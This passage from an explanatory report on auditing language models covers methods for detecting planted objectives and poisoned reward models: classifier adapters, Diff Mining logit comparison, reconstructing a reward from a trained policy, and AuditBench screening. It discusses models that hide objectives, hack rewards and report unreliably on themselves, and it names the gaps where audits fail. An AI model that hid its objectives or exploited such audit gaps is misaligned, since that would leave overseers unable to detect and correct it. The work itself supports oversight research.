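The equal mix of exploiting and clean responses also makes the method look more precise than it would be if exploits were rare. If only 100 of 10,000 responses exploited an error, the adapter in the third row would flag about 97 of them and about 465 clean ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. An auditor would then have to rely on the written reviews, which Dietz and colleagues consider more reliable than the verdicts.

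This model also may not be able to report on itself reliably. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the replication and the ordinary Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and reward hacking, and judged both models' self-reports to be unreliable. The adapter's training may overcome this problem, but it would make methods that treat a model's plain answers as the truth less accurate.

#### Diff Mining

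Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, don't ask the model anything. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary text and compare their logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token:

difference = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

At each position in the text, the method records the tokens whose logits rose most, typically 100, and then finds the tokens that appear most often across these lists. About 1,000 texts with 30 positions each are enough.

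The comparison can detect changes far too small to notice in the model's answers. If the logit for "chocolate" rises by 2 relative to all the others, a probability of one in a million becomes about seven in a million. The word will still almost never appear out of place, but the shift is easy to measure.

For the replication, variants of "AI" topped the list, followed by "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "atomic". Kocher and colleagues linked the listed tokens to about a third of the 52 invented errors, though the paper's wording varies between "roughly", "at least" and "more than" a third. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish text brought up colour words, which match one of the held-out errors, and a set of mathematics problems brought up one about expressing probabilities as odds.

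But the researchers had the full list of errors when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know where to look but not what was wrong. However, in separate tests on models with a different hidden topic, an AI agent that received the token list identified the topic better than one without it. The method also needs the original model, so it doesn't help when the developer never released that model.

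### From the model back to the reward

Marks and colleagues invented the errors, stated them in documents and trained the model on those documents. The three successful teams all found the documents. Dietz and colleagues' reviewer could name the Oxford study because the documents described it, and the variants of "AI" at the top of Kocher and colleagues' list may well come from the documents too. A policy trained against a poisoned reward model would not have been trained on such documents. It would only have the habits that the scores reinforced, perhaps with no general objective behind them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit documents may have made their test unrealistically easy. Their results are good evidence that auditors can find a learned objective when they have the training data, but nobody in these studies had to identify a tampered reward model from the policy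 it produced.

In theory, an investigator can calculate the reward from the policy by rearranging the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training:

reward = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt

In the earlier example with β at 0.5, training multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by about 22,000. The natural logarithm of that is about 10, and multiplying by β gives 5. The investigator can therefore recover the scorer's five-point preference for the harmful reply without access to the scorer.

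To test whether a reward model can be recovered from the models trained on it, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains language models against a known reward model for toxicity and then tries to reconstruct it. *IR³* (2026) trains a new reward network to distinguish the trained model's response from several responses by the starting model. It acknowledges that different reward functions can produce the same policy, so the reconstructed reward may not match the one used in training.

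The calculation has several other weaknesses. If the policy never wrote the harmful reply during training, the reply's odds barely changed, so the ratio doesn't reveal the scorer's preference for it. If the developer also fine-tuned the policy on example answers, the ratio mixes the effects of both stages. The investigator also has to compare the two models on the right prompts, because a planted preference may not show up in the ratio without its trigger, just as it doesn't show up in the scorer's accuracy on clean data.

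Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what the scorer rewarded. As with direct tests of a scorer, the investigator would still need outside records to show that someone had planted the error.

Better tests would help, but they are hard to build. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. To qualify, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven qualified, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. A fair test for tampering would involve training several policies, some against poisoned reward models and some against clean ones, and asking auditors to identify which were which without access to the reward models.

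When OpenAI looked for the source of the goblins in GPT-5.1's answers, it could compare personalities and run the suspect reward signal on pairs of similar answers to see which one scored higher. Someone outside the company could have counted the mentions of goblins, but couldn't have told whether they came from a faulty reward signal or a batch of odd training examples.
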